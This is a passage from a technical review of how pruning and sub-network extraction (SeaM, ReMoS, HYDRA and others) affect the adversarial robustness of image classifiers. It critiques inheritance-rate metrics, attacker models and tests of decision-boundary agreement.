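They then simulated a hardware fault that fixes random weights at zero, as can happen on chips that store weights in physical components. Such a fault has the same effect as a zero in a mask, except that the weights are not chosen and the network is not retrained afterward. With 40% of its weights at zero, the unpruned network's accuracy under PGD fell to 60.5%, and its clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 70.4%. With 80% at zero, it was close to guessing. Pruned networks were not consistently more fragile than unpruned ones, but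 adversarially trained networks deteriorated sooner than ordinary ones. A robust original may therefore tolerate random removal of weights less well. The results give only a rough indication, because they varied widely between the five runs, with standard deviations of around 30 points in some cases.

A clean search can even improve robustness. Sazdar and colleagues learned masks for unfamiliar kinds of pictures that removed 80% of the weights. On two datasets, the resulting networks outperformed the full ones under one-step attacks and PGD at nearly every strength. But the full networks had only ordinary training, so the comparison doesn't show whether such a mask would preserve robustness gained through adversarial training.

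### A robust search for a narrower task

HYDRA, HARP and S2AP all keep every class of the original. The closest work on a change of task is *Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better* (2023), in which Fu, Yuan and colleagues extracted sub-networks from ImageNet networks with either adversarial or ordinary training and used them for other classification problems.

One of their methods, which resembles SeaM, learns a mask for each new task on clean pictures and leaves the original's weights unchanged. Sub-networks from adversarially trained originals were consistently more accurate on the new tasks, but only clean accuracy was compared. The robustness figures come from another method, which alternates between removing the smallest weights and adversarial training. With ResNet18, these sub-networks were 55.8% accurate under attack with 20% of the weights removed and 47.7% with 89% removed. Sub-networks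 produced from ordinary originals without adversarial training were 27.9% and 19.9% accurate at the same levels.

The gap was about 28 points at both levels, so the robust procedure didn't slow the decline as more weights were removed. Its advantage probably came from adversarial training rather than a better choice of weights. The attack must have been mild, because ordinary networks score close to zero under strong attacks at the usual budget.

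A robust term could enter SeaM's objective like this:

O = (1 − λ) × clean cross-entropy + λ × cross-entropy on attacked pictures + α × weight retention rate

This is SeaM's objective when λ is 0, and it has the same form as Zheng and colleagues' objective for BERT when λ is 1. The attack would have to pass through the head so that it searches for ways to confuse the target classes with one another. Fu and colleagues' experiments with random and trained networks suggest starting from an original that was adversarially trained on the same classes.

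The main drawback is the extra computation. An ordinary update needs one gradient calculation, while an update with both loss terms and seven-step PGD needs about nine. At the four seconds per round that Qi and colleagues reported for VGG16, 100 rounds would take about an hour instead of seven minutes. HYDRA needed only about 10% more total computation than magnitude pruning because the training before and after its search was already adversarial. S2AP adds another 6% to 23% to the search time.

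A one-step attack would take less computation. Zhao (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, found that using one for adversarial fine-tuning cut training time to a quarter. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 0.39 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. The loss may be larger or smaller in mask searches. Fu and colleagues found robust masks in random networks with one-step attacks too, but seven-step PGD always gave better ones.

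The search would probably also keep more weights. Suppose that α is 1, so that keeping another 5% of the weights adds 0.05 to the penalty. If the sub-network already gives the correct class a typical probability of 0.95 on ordinary pictures, the extra weights would have to raise it to about 0.999 to be worth keeping. On attacked pictures, where the probability might be only 0.40, raising it to just over 0.42 would be enough. A developer could increase α to keep fewer weights, but would then give up some of the robustness that the new term was meant to protect.

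Small target tasks may also have too few training images for the robust search. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the search helped little until it had about 5,000 images. Five classes of CIFAR-100 provide 2,500, although a mask for five classes may need fewer images than a mask for ten.

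## Whether resisting old attacks counts as robustness

The main evidence that removing weights removes vulnerabilities is a fall in the defect inheritance rate. This shows that fewer old attacks work on the derived model, but not how well it would resist new ones. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a sub-network is safer and both be right, if one is thinking of an attacker who reuses old attacks and the other of an attacker who designs new ones.

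### The attacker behind each measure

Zhang and colleagues, who built ReMoS, assume that the attacker has the public original but can't see the derived model's weights or training data. They consider this realistic because developers usually keep derived models on a server. The inheritance rate is the right measure for this attacker, but different tests are needed for other attackers.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | Suitable measure |
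|---|---|---|
| The original and a rough idea of the task | Make examples on the original | Defect inheritance rate |
| The original, the extraction tool and similar pictures | Extract a similar sub-network and make examples on it | Transfer from the imitation |
| Access to the sub-network's answers | Adjust a picture until the answer changes | Accuracy under attacks that use only the answers |
| The sub-network itself | Follow its gradients | Robust accuracy under a fresh attack |

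A developer who shrinks a network to fit on a phone gives a copy to everyone who installs the app, so the last row applies. The second row is easy to overlook, but SeaM's code is public, so an attacker who suspects that a bird classifier came from SeaM could collect bird pictures and run the same search on the same original network. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues, who built SeaM, report a test of this kind or a new attack on the derived models.

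Accuracy on old adversarial examples is only an upper limit on robust accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model. The gap can be large, as Mądry and colleagues found when they tested both transferred and fresh attacks.

The inheritance rate is a better measure of robustness to the backdoors in the ReMoS tests than of robustness to adversarial examples. If the derived model no longer reacts to the planted trigger, that backdoor no longer works. Adversarial examples don't have to be planted, so an attacker whose old examples fail can look for new ones.

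### A low rate without robustness

A low inheritance rate does not necessarily mean that a network is robust. In the ReMoS tests, networks trained from scratch on the target problem had the lowest rates because they share no weights with the original. But they had only ordinary training, which gives almost no protection against new attacks.

In *Renofeation* (2020), Chin, Zhang and Marculescu found the same contrast. An attack designed for networks with only the last layer retrained also fooled networks with every layer fine-tuned. Networks trained from random weights resisted it much better, though they were often much less accurate. The attack depends on features that the derived network shares with the public one, so a network with different features can resist it and still have weaknesses of its own.

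Zhang and colleagues' tests of DELTA support this explanation from the opposite case. DELTA is a fine-tuning method that trains the new network to produce internal signals similar to the original's. It sometimes improved accuracy, but its inheritance rates on ResNet18 were above 75%. The rate seems to depend largely on how closely the derived network resembles the original. Resemblance is harmful when the original has many weaknesses, but a developer who starts from a robust original wants to keep some resemblance.

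The rate also depends on the attack. For fine-tuned networks, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 75.5% for attacks on the layer just before the output and 51.9% for attacks on neurons throughout the network. Some groups of the second kind averaged as little as 40%. None of these figures measures the share of all the original's weaknesses that survived, because each covers only the weaknesses that one kind of attack finds.

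Both groups found lower rates for ResNet50 than for the smaller ResNet18 and suggest that extra weights make a network more robust. They cite Mądry and colleagues, whose evidence on network size came from fresh attacks and adversarial training, but old attacks on ordinarily trained networks measure something else. The idea that extra weights help is also in tension with the claim that SeaM does better than ReMoS because it removes more weights. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate on adversarial examples may not be comprehensive, but defend it as representative and widely used.

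### How to read SeaM's rates

Even as a measure of resistance to old attacks, SeaM's inheritance rates are ambiguous. With both networks, they are slightly lower than the error rates on ordinary pictures. If the malicious set contains an attacked version of every test picture, SeaM's models did slightly better on attacked pictures than on ordinary ones, because an attack with no effect would produce an inheritance rate equal to the ordinary error rate.

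If the set contains only pictures the model first classified correctly, an ineffective attack would produce a rate of 0%. SeaM's rate of 19% with ResNet18 would then mean that the attack changed almost one correct answer in five. Accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 64%, because the model classifies 79% of the pictures correctly before the attack and 81% of those correctly after it. The next table applies both assumptions to Qi and colleagues' averages. The last column is approximate because the averages cover five datasets.

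| Network and method | Ordinary error | Inheritance rate | Accuracy under attack if the set includes every picture | Accuracy under attack if it includes only pictures first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, fine-tuning only | 20% | 79% | 21% | 17% |
| ResNet18, ReMoS | 26% | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| ResNet18, SeaM | 21% | 19% | 81% | 64% |
| ResNet50, fine-tuning only | 15% | 66% | 34% | 29% |
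| ResNet50, ReMoS | 18% | 19% | 81% | 66% |
| ResNet50, SeaM | 16% | 14% | 86% | 72% |

SeaM does better under both assumptions. Under the first, it stopped the old attacks almost completely, but under the second, they still lowered its accuracy by 12 to 15 points.

The papers describe the selection only briefly. Zhang and colleagues say that the malicious set consists of "generated misclassified samples", without specifying which model had to misclassify them. It can't have been the original alone, because that model has 1,000 general classes and no outputs for most of the 200 bird species in one of the target problems. For the attacks on neurons throughout the network, they kept the last picture that each run produced and mention no further selection. Qi and colleagues generated their examples with the same software and settings as the ReMoS tests.

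The second assumption is more plausible, since an attack is unlikely to help SeaM with both networks. Anyone can check this with the materials both groups have released. *ReMoS-artifact* (Zhang, 2022) provides trained models and logs for reproducing the results, and Qi and colleagues include a script that calculates the inheritance rate. Running such a script with a perturbation budget of zero would show the rate an ineffective attack produces. A result of 0% would confirm that the set excludes pictures the model already got wrong, while a result equal to the ordinary error rate would mean it includes them.

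If each model has its own malicious set, the rates also have different denominators. A model that classifies only easy pictures correctly is attacked only on those. Reporting every model's accuracy on the same attacked pictures and on their unattacked versions would avoid the problem.

### SeaM's two sets of networks

The abstract of SeaM's paper reports that its sub-networks keep 10.11% of the weights and that reusing them leads to 57% fewer inherited defects, but the two figures come from different networks.

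| | Accuracy experiments | Attack experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | VGG16, ResNet20, ResNet50 | ResNet18, ResNet50 |
| Weights kept | About 10% | About 50% before fine-tuning |
| Training after the search | None | Fine-tuning on the target data |
| Target classes | Taken from the original's classes | Five new datasets |
| Tested with adversarial examples | No | Yes, with examples made on the original |

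The attack experiments therefore can't show how the smaller sub-networks respond even to old attacks. These sub-networks might resist more attacks because they lose more weights, or fewer because they skip the fine-tuning that moves the remaining weights away from the original's values.

In one of the attack experiments, Qi and colleagues removed between 30% and 70% of ResNet18's weights before fine-tuning, and the inheritance rate fell substantially as they removed more. This is some of the best evidence that removal matters, because the amount removed was the only thing they set out to change. It doesn't show that the removed weights were faulty, since the rate could also have fallen because fine-tuning had more to rebuild. A comparison with random masks at the same retention rates would separate the two explanations.

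### Removal and retraining

Retraining with Dropout can lower the inheritance rate substantially, even when nothing is removed from the model. In Qi and colleagues' tests, adding Dropout to ordinary fine-tuning of ResNet18 lowered the rate by 35 points, more than half of the 60-point drop that SeaM achieved without Dropout. The results for ReMoS on ResNet18 also depended on Dropout. Its average rate was 15% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used Dropout, while Qi and colleagues measured 40% without Dropout and 20% with it.

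Researchers need to vary removal and retraining separately, and use fresh attacks, to learn how each affects robustness. Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) come close to doing this with structured pruning in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, which they later revised. They removed channels from an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 that recognizes the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They ranked the channels either by weight size or by the estimated change in loss from removing them, then compared several ways of retraining.

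| Treatment | Fewer operations | Accuracy under PGD, ranked by effect on loss | Accuracy under PGD, ranked by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.28% | 9.28% |
| Pruning without adversarial fine-tuning | 74.83% | 7.46% | 8.11% |
| Pruning and adversarial fine-tuning | 74.83% | 21.30% | 21.25% |
| The same, with a separate pruning share for each layer | 72.62% | 25.26% | 23.94% |

Pruning removed most of the computation but, without adversarial fine-tuning, left the network slightly weaker under attack. Adversarial fine-tuning added 13 to 14 points. Setting a separate share of channels to remove for each layer added another three to four points, although those networks also kept slightly more of their operations. The choice of ranking changed the result by at most 1.3 points.

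The type of adversarial fine-tuning mattered even more in Bai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. They cut about 74% of a ResNet's operations and retrained it with each of three standard methods. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.5% with PGD-based training, 40.5% with MART, and 52.0% with TRADES. MART gives extra weight to pictures the network gets wrong, while TRADES penalizes differences between the network's outputs for a picture and its attacked version. Across three ways of ranking the channels, results ranged only from 48.0% to 48.8% for a more lightly pruned ResNet, and from 53.2% to 55.4% for VGG16.

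Bai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and the share of channels removed from each layer matter more than the ranking. This is consistent with the view that robustness survives if the search selects for it, because they use attacks to set those shares. For each layer, they shift the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on attacked pictures. If the loss rises sharply, they remove fewer channels from that layer. Their method therefore searches for robustness when deciding how much to remove from each layer, rather than which individual weights to keep.

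Their absolute figures are safer to compare with each other than with those from other studies, because their attack may have been weaker or their settings different. Their ordinary, unpruned ResNet scored 11% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, whereas strong attacks usually reduce the accuracy of such networks to almost zero. Their pruned VGG16 scored up to 55.4%, compared with 45.1% for the unpruned, adversarially trained VGG16 in Piras and colleagues' tests of masks. Their networks also kept all the original classes, so the experiments didn't test what happens when the task narrows.

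Retraining doesn't always remove a weakness. Barsbey and colleagues found that the vulnerabilities of compressible networks persisted under adversarial training. Retraining could also make a network less resistant to attacks if its loss gives little weight to attacked pictures, because it improves only what the loss measures. The gains in Bai and colleagues' tests came from fine-tuning that included such pictures.

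SeaM's attack experiments used only ordinary fine-tuning. If a developer applied the same procedure to an adversarially trained original, the changes to the network might lower the inheritance rate but also remove the protection of adversarial training, which would lower robust accuracy. A developer who measured only the inheritance rate would mistake this loss of robustness for an improvement.

### The effect of fewer classes

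Even a fresh attack can give a misleading comparison if the original and the sub-network choose among different classes. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the original gives "truck" a score of 5.2, "dog" 5.0 and "cat" 3.1. The original misclassifies the picture as a truck. If the target problem includes only dogs and cats, the same network restricted to those two classes correctly classifies the picture as a dog, by a margin of 1.9, even though its weights and scores are unchanged.

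The attacker in this example used the budget to make the dog look like a truck. A new attack on the restricted network would instead try to make the dog look like a cat. It might succeed where the old one failed, so a test with old examples exaggerates the benefit of having fewer classes.

Some of the benefit is real, however. If no allowed change to a picture can push any of the other 99 classes above the correct one, none can push one of the other four target classes above it. With a perfect attack, restricting the choice to the five target classes therefore never reduces robust accuracy on pictures from those classes, and can raise it because the attacker has fewer wrong answers to aim for.

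To measure the effect of the mask, a developer therefore needs a third model, the original with all its weights but only the target classes as possible answers. The difference between the sub-network and the original then has two parts:

sub-network − original = (restricted original − original) + (sub-network − restricted original)

Each term is robust accuracy on the same pictures, measured with a new attack on the model being tested. The first bracket is the effect of having fewer classes, and the second is the effect of removing weights. Suppose the original scores 30%, the restricted original 45% and the sub-network 40%. The sub-network appears ten points more robust than the original because having fewer classes added 15 points, while removing weights took away five.

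SeaM's head complicates the comparison because its output can depend on the scores of unwanted classes, so an attacker can exploit those scores. In the example, a head that added half the truck score to the cat score would raise "cat" to 5.7, enough to beat "dog". The control for SeaM should be the full original model with a head trained in the same way as the sub-network's, and the attack should follow gradients through the head. The same control would also show whether SeaM's gains in ordinary accuracy come from the mask.

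This control matters even more for single-class problems, which account for 220 of SeaM's 304 sub-networks. If the task is to decide whether a picture shows a cat, an attack causes an error only if it moves the picture into or out of the cat class. Turning a dog into a truck has no effect, because "not a cat" is still correct. In the CIFAR-100 superclass problems, the five classes resemble one another, so an attacker still has similar wrong classes to target, and restricting the classes probably helps less.

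The number of classes doesn't explain SeaM's lower inheritance rates, because all the models in that comparison had the same target classes. It would matter if a fresh attack on the sub-networks that keep about 10% of the weights were compared with the same attack on their originals, but Qi and colleagues didn't run that test.

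## Whether the sub-network keeps the original's decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered so that it crosses this boundary, so a picture is robust if its distance to the boundary is greater than the largest change the attacker can make. Test accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each picture is on, so it can't measure this distance.

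The next table shows this with two invented pictures, A and B, and an attack budget of 8/255. Every network in it classifies both correctly when there is no attack.

| Network | Distance from A to the boundary | Distance from B | Pictures that withstand an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5/255 | 12/255 | B |
| Sub-network with the same boundary | 5/255 | 12/255 | B |
| Sub-network whose boundary is farther from A | 10/255 | 12/255 | A and B |
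| Sub-network whose boundary is closer to B | 5/255 | 6/255 | None |
| Sub-network with both changes | 10/255 | 6/255 | A |

If removing weights removes vulnerabilities, the boundary between the target classes should move away from pictures like A. If the vulnerabilities lie in weights the task needs, it should stay roughly where it was. If pruning creates new weaknesses, it should move closer to pictures like B. According to the fourth view, the direction depends on whether the search included attacked pictures. The sub-network with both changes scores 50%, like the original, but has a different weakness, so even robust accuracy can miss a change in the boundary.

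### Pictures that pruning loses

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023), in *Samples on Thin Ice*, compared pruned networks with their full versions image by image. They used three robust pruning methods on CIFAR-10: HYDRA, ATMC (which builds adversarial training into compression), and a method based on the optimization technique ADMM. They first attacked 12 pruned networks with AutoAttack. Eleven were less robust than in earlier tests, by 1.2 to 7.1 points. The new test used 1,000 images, so a difference of one or two points could be chance, but most of the drops were larger.

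They then used an attack that looks for the smallest successful change to estimate how far each test picture was from the full network's boundary. The table shows the results for networks with 95% of their weights removed. "Lost" pictures are those that only the full network classified correctly, and "gained" pictures are those that only the pruned network did. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen lost picture was closer to the boundary than a randomly chosen picture that both networks got right.

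| Method and network | Earlier robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lost | Gained | Probability that a lost picture was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 43.2% | 36.3% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 0.927 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 42.8% | 35.7% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 0.894 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 44.2% | 43.0% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 0.894 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 44.0% | 38.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.914 |
| HYDRA, wide ResNet | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 0.952 |
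| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 48.7% | 45.1% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 0.944 |

The ResNet-18 pruned with ADMM has almost the same clean accuracy as its full version, 79.5% against 79.4%, because pruning corrects about as many errors as it introduces. But on 9.1% of the pictures, one network is right and the other is wrong.

Pruning seems to have shifted the boundary slightly rather than redrawn it, since it mostly affected pictures that were already close to it. Many of these were probably within the attacker's budget before pruning, so misclassifying them now lowers clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. Robust accuracy depends instead on pictures about 8/255 from the boundary, because a small shift can move some of them into the attacker's reach and others out of it. Piras and colleagues did not sort pictures by distance from the boundary, and all their methods also retrain the remaining weights, so the changes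 don't come from the masks alone.

### Changed answers behind equal accuracy

Other kinds of compression can also change individual answers with little change in accuracy. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested image networks whose numbers had been rounded to eight bits to run on small devices. Conversions that preserved accuracy still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of the answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared compressed language models with their originals in 1,707 settings. The median share of items that switched between right and wrong was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points.

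Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, explains how many answers change. She uses the margin between a model's two leading answers, here measured as the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. For small changes to the model,

share of answers that change ≈ density of margins near zero × average shift in margin ÷ 2

The estimate is halved because only shifts towards the boundary can change an answer, and compression lowers margins about as often as it raises them. If 10% of decisions fall within each unit of margin near zero and the average shift is 0.2 units, about 1% of the answers change. Felicio tested 802 altered copies, including some pruned ones, of 19 language models and found that unrelated kinds of compression followed nearly the same curve for a given model and set of texts.

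This symmetry probably doesn't hold under attack. An attacker looks for the nearest point on the boundary in thousands of directions. If random changes push the boundary outwards in half of those directions and inwards in the rest, the attacker can use the inward ones. A mask that disturbs the boundary at random could therefore leave clean accuracy unchanged but lower robust accuracy.

Margins are also less reliable for predicting which answers will change when compression is heavy. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, low margins identified the answers likely to change, but only when the conversion preserved accuracy. Conversions that changed most of the answers also changed ones with high margins.

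### A test of agreement near the boundary

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that accuracy is the wrong test for a decomposed network. Earlier work, including the activity-based methods for splitting a classifier by class, relied mainly on accuracy. Lee and colleagues instead ask whether the recombined parts still give the original network's answers near its decision boundary.

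Lee and colleagues define the boundary neighbourhood as all inputs within a distance τ of the original's decision boundary. Disagreement is the probability that the reassembled model and the original give different answers to an input from that neighbourhood. They use the score margin, which is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, in place of distance because nobody can calculate the exact distance to the boundary in a large network. They test the 20% of test inputs with the lowest margins and allow at most 10% disagreement.

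They also require that no two parts share more than half of their combined units and that each part leave out at least 30% of the original. Without these limits, a developer could pass the test by copying the whole network for every class.

Their procedure, SAVED, has four steps:

1. It creates one component per class, which outputs the score for that class and the highest score among the others.
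2. It uses PGD to find a changed input that gets a different answer from the original network. It then tests the midpoint between the two inputs, keeps whichever half still contains a switch in the answer, and repeats. Ten rounds shrink the gap to about a thousandth of its original length.
3. It learns a mask for each component from ordinary inputs and these boundary inputs. The weights stay frozen, and the masks normally remove half of the neurons or channels.
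4. It reassembles the components, chooses the class whose component gives its own class the highest score, and checks the three limits.

The third step is similar to SeaM's search because both freeze the weights and use a straight-through estimator. But SeaM uses only ordinary images, and it masks individual weights.

### Results on text and pictures

Lee and colleagues tested small versions of BERT on two text datasets, DBpedia (14 classes) and AG News (four classes). They compared SAVED with Wanda, which removes weights based on their size and the activity of their inputs, and with a method that ranks units by how much information they carry about the labels.

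| Data and method | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, SAVED | 5.21% | 36.29% | Passes |
| AG News, SAVED | 21.25% | 39.50% | Too much disagreement |
| DBpedia, SAVED with masks initialized from weight sizes | 12.72% | 92.23% | Fails both limits |
| DBpedia, Wanda on single weights | 0.97% | 99.40% | Too much overlap |
| DBpedia, Wanda on whole units | 37.95% | 98.85% | Fails both limits |
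| DBpedia, ranking by information | 34.91% | 86.68% | Fails both limits |

All the DBpedia masks in the table remove half of the network, so the amount removed doesn't explain why some agree with the original much better than others. Lee and colleagues suggest that each AG News component has to cover a broader range of meanings because AG News has fewer classes, but they point out that the two datasets also differ in subject and vocabulary.

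Lee and colleagues also tested ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, an image transformer, on CIFAR-10. Both networks exceeded the disagreement limit whenever the components were separate enough. Masks over single weights could bring the answers closer to the original's, but then the components overlapped almost completely. They report these image results only as passes and failures, without disagreement rates.

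The overlap limit matters to someone dividing a network into distinct modules, but a developer who needs one sub-network for one task doesn't care whether another task's mask would keep the same weights. Wanda's failure on DBpedia is therefore encouraging for extraction, because it shows that removing half of the individual weights can leave almost all of the low-margin answers unchanged. However, SeaM usually removes about 90%, and Lee and colleagues' image results don't show how agreement changes at that level.

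The results for individual classes are less encouraging. The median DBpedia component disagreed with the original on 6.75% of the inputs tested, but the worst disagreed on 50.72%. The reassembled model did much better than its worst component because the other components could correct that component's errors. A developer who extracts a sub-network for a single class, as in most of SeaM's experiments, doesn't get this correction.

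### What the guarantee covers

Lee and colleagues offer a theorem that connects their measurement to the true neighbourhood of the boundary. With probability at least 1 − δ,

| true disagreement − measured disagreement | ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

They define n as the number of inputs in the whole sample, but they measure disagreement only on the low-margin inputs, so n should count only those. Their calculations appear to use this smaller number. With δ at 0.05, their corrections of 0.0115 for DBpedia and 0.0348 for AG News imply about 14,000 and 1,520 inputs, which are 20% of the standard test sets of 70,000 and 7,600 texts. With n as they define it, the corrections would be smaller, at 0.0051 and 0.0156, but DBpedia would still pass and AG News would still fail.

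A more serious problem is that the theorem treats inputs with low margins as if they were those close to the boundary. Its proof covers the error from testing a limited number of inputs, but not the error from testing low-margin inputs instead of those close to the boundary, which more data would not remove.

The pictures with the lowest margins can differ greatly from those closest to the decision boundary, because a picture's distance from the boundary is roughly its margin divided by the margin's sensitivity to changes in the picture, as in Guo and colleagues' safety margin. Suppose one picture has a margin of 10 and a sensitivity of 1,000, and another has a margin of 1 and a sensitivity of 20. The first is about 0.01 from the boundary and the second 0.05. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can fool the network on the first picture but not on the second. A test on low-margin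 pictures might include only the second.

Strong attacks on ordinary image classifiers with a budget of 8/255 succeed for almost every picture, so nearly the whole test set lies within that distance of the decision boundary. The lowest-margin 20% leaves out most of these pictures.

Even if the test covered the right pictures, it would compare the two networks' answers only on those pictures. The sub-networks in this section's first table all agree with the original on A and B, but their boundaries lie at different distances from A and B. A low disagreement rate is therefore evidence that a sub-network resembles the original, but it doesn't establish that the two are equally robust. Lee and colleagues don't measure robust accuracy.

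### Copying the boundary copies its weaknesses

If a sub-network gives the same answer as the original for every version of each picture that the attacker's budget allows, the two networks have the same adversarial examples. Their robust accuracy is therefore identical, and the defect inheritance rate is 100%. For a fair comparison, the original must choose among the target classes only, as in the control described in the previous section.

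An imperfect copy inherits most of the weaknesses. If the two models disagree on a share d of the adversarial examples that fool the original, the sub-network gives the original's wrong answer to all the others, so

defect inheritance rate ≥ 1 − d

If the sub-network disagrees with the original on 5% of the adversarial examples that fooled the original (d = 5%), at least 95% of those examples also fool the sub-network. The rate can be higher, because the sub-network may choose a different wrong class when it disagrees. Lee and colleagues' 5.21% can't be used as d because they measured it on ordinary texts.

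Whether a sub-network should copy the original's decision boundary faithfully depends on how robust the original is. A classifier that has had only ordinary training has almost no robustness to adversarial attacks, so a faithful copy has almost none either. If the original has had adversarial training and withstands attacks on half of the images, an exact copy withstands attacks on the same half. A sub-network can be more robust than the original only by disagreeing with it on inputs that the original gets wrong.

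Agreement with the original is a different goal from robustness. If the original classifies an attacked image of a wolf as a bear and the sub-network correctly classifies it as a wolf, Lee and colleagues' measure counts an error. A robust mask search, such as the one Piras and colleagues improved with S2AP, would favour the sub-network because it compares the output with the correct class.

The target classes in SeaM's inheritance tests were new, so the original had no boundary between them to copy. The low inheritance rates therefore don't show whether extraction copies a boundary, and the weaknesses that did carry over must have come from shared features. A sub-network extracted for some of the original's own classes could inherit the boundary itself.

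Methods for identifying stolen networks depend on copies keeping some of the original's decision boundary. *IPGuard* (2019) marks a classifier with inputs close to its boundary and checks whether a suspected copy gives them the same labels. It finds these inputs by optimization, since random sampling would almost never hit the boundary. One setting controls how far the inputs lie from the boundary. Unrelated classifiers are more likely to agree with the original on inputs farther away, so the boundary's exact position is more specific to one network than the labels it gives elsewhere. The fingerprints that Wang and colleagues designed to survive pruning show that some of a network's responses to individual inputs can last after most of its weights are gone.

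A robust boundary may be harder to copy than an ordinary one. In their survey, Piras and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier only has to put the training pictures on the right side of its boundary, while a robust one also has to keep the boundary some distance from each picture. This requires a boundary with more bends, which a network with fewer weights is less able to represent. By this argument, as a search removes weights, the boundary of an adversarially trained original would lose its shape sooner than that of an ordinary one.

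### How separable trained networks are

A mask can preserve one part of a network's behaviour and remove another only if the two depend on different weights. Lee and colleagues think image networks fail their test because the information about each class is spread over many shared features, whereas BERT keeps more of it in separate units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports the view that language models have separable parts, based on the overlap between the most important neurons for different tasks in six models.

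But a network can be modular even if its individual neurons are not. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate functions in combinations of neurons. They tried to separate a picture's content from its artistic style in Swin-Base, an image transformer. To score the separation of style, they measured how often pictures that were similar in the part meant for style shared a style, and divided this by the same rate for the part meant for content. They scored content the same way, with the two parts swapped. A score of 1 means no separation.

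| How they divided the network's signals | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Into groups of single neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| After rotating the signals | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| After a more general linear transformation | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Several other kinds of image network also separated best after the general transformation. ResNets, which most extraction studies use, were the main exception, because style remained hard to isolate in them.

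Masking can increase a feature's relative influence, as an invented example shows. Suppose one neuron outputs outline + texture and another outputs outline − texture. A neuron in the next layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 1, which gives 4 × outline + 2 × texture. A mask can remove either connection, leaving 3 × outline + 3 × texture or outline − texture. Either way, texture goes from having half as much influence as outline to having the same amount. Changing both weights to 2 would remove texture completely, but a mask can only remove connections.

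If texture is the fragile feature, a mask over these two connections makes the neuron easier to attack. Larger networks offer far more combinations, and Sehwag and colleagues' robust search made an ordinary network fairly robust by masking alone. Even so, a method that can only keep or delete weights may be unable to remove a weakness that is separable in principle.

### Training networks to come apart

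Some recent work trains networks differently so that they are easier to divide. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks on five arithmetic tasks at once, with a penalty on weight size that drives many weights to zero. They then disabled each weight in turn, recorded how much each task's output changed, and kept only the weights that mattered most for a task.

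Without the penalty, these sub-networks were large and lost part of their accuracy. With a strong penalty, they were much smaller, stayed close to the full network's accuracy on their own task and did worse on the others. The specialization was mainly in the deeper layers. The deepest layer scored 0.883 with the strong penalty and 0.277 without it on a measure of how far important weights served individual tasks. The first layer changed much less, so the tasks still shared their early processing. If image classifiers behave the same way, sub-networks for different classes will share any fragile features that the early layers compute.

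*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* gets a similar effect by letting blocks of neurons compete for each picture. On 100 ImageNet classes, a network with four competing blocks was 57.8% accurate, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network, and the choice of block was far more informative about the picture's class. Blocks worked reliably on their own only if the network had used one block at a time during training. When all the blocks stayed active, they specialized but still depended on one another.

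The separation is still incomplete. Switching off a block in the last hidden layer lowered accuracy by 27.3 points on the classes that mainly used it and by 9.2 points on the others. For a block one layer earlier, the drops were 22.4 and 11.4 points, and the difference between them was hardly larger than in an ordinary network divided into the same blocks. Removing the blocks that a target problem doesn't use would therefore also move the boundary between the classes that remain.

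Training for separability could also affect robustness directly. As Shi and colleagues strengthened their penalty, the variation in the network's signals became concentrated in fewer directions. Barsbey and colleagues found that networks with a few dominant directions in their weights are easier to attack. A network that is easier to divide could therefore have a less robust decision boundary, which would make copying that boundary less useful. However, concentrated signals don't necessarily mean concentrated weights, and a penalty on single weights can also limit how much each neuron amplifies a change.
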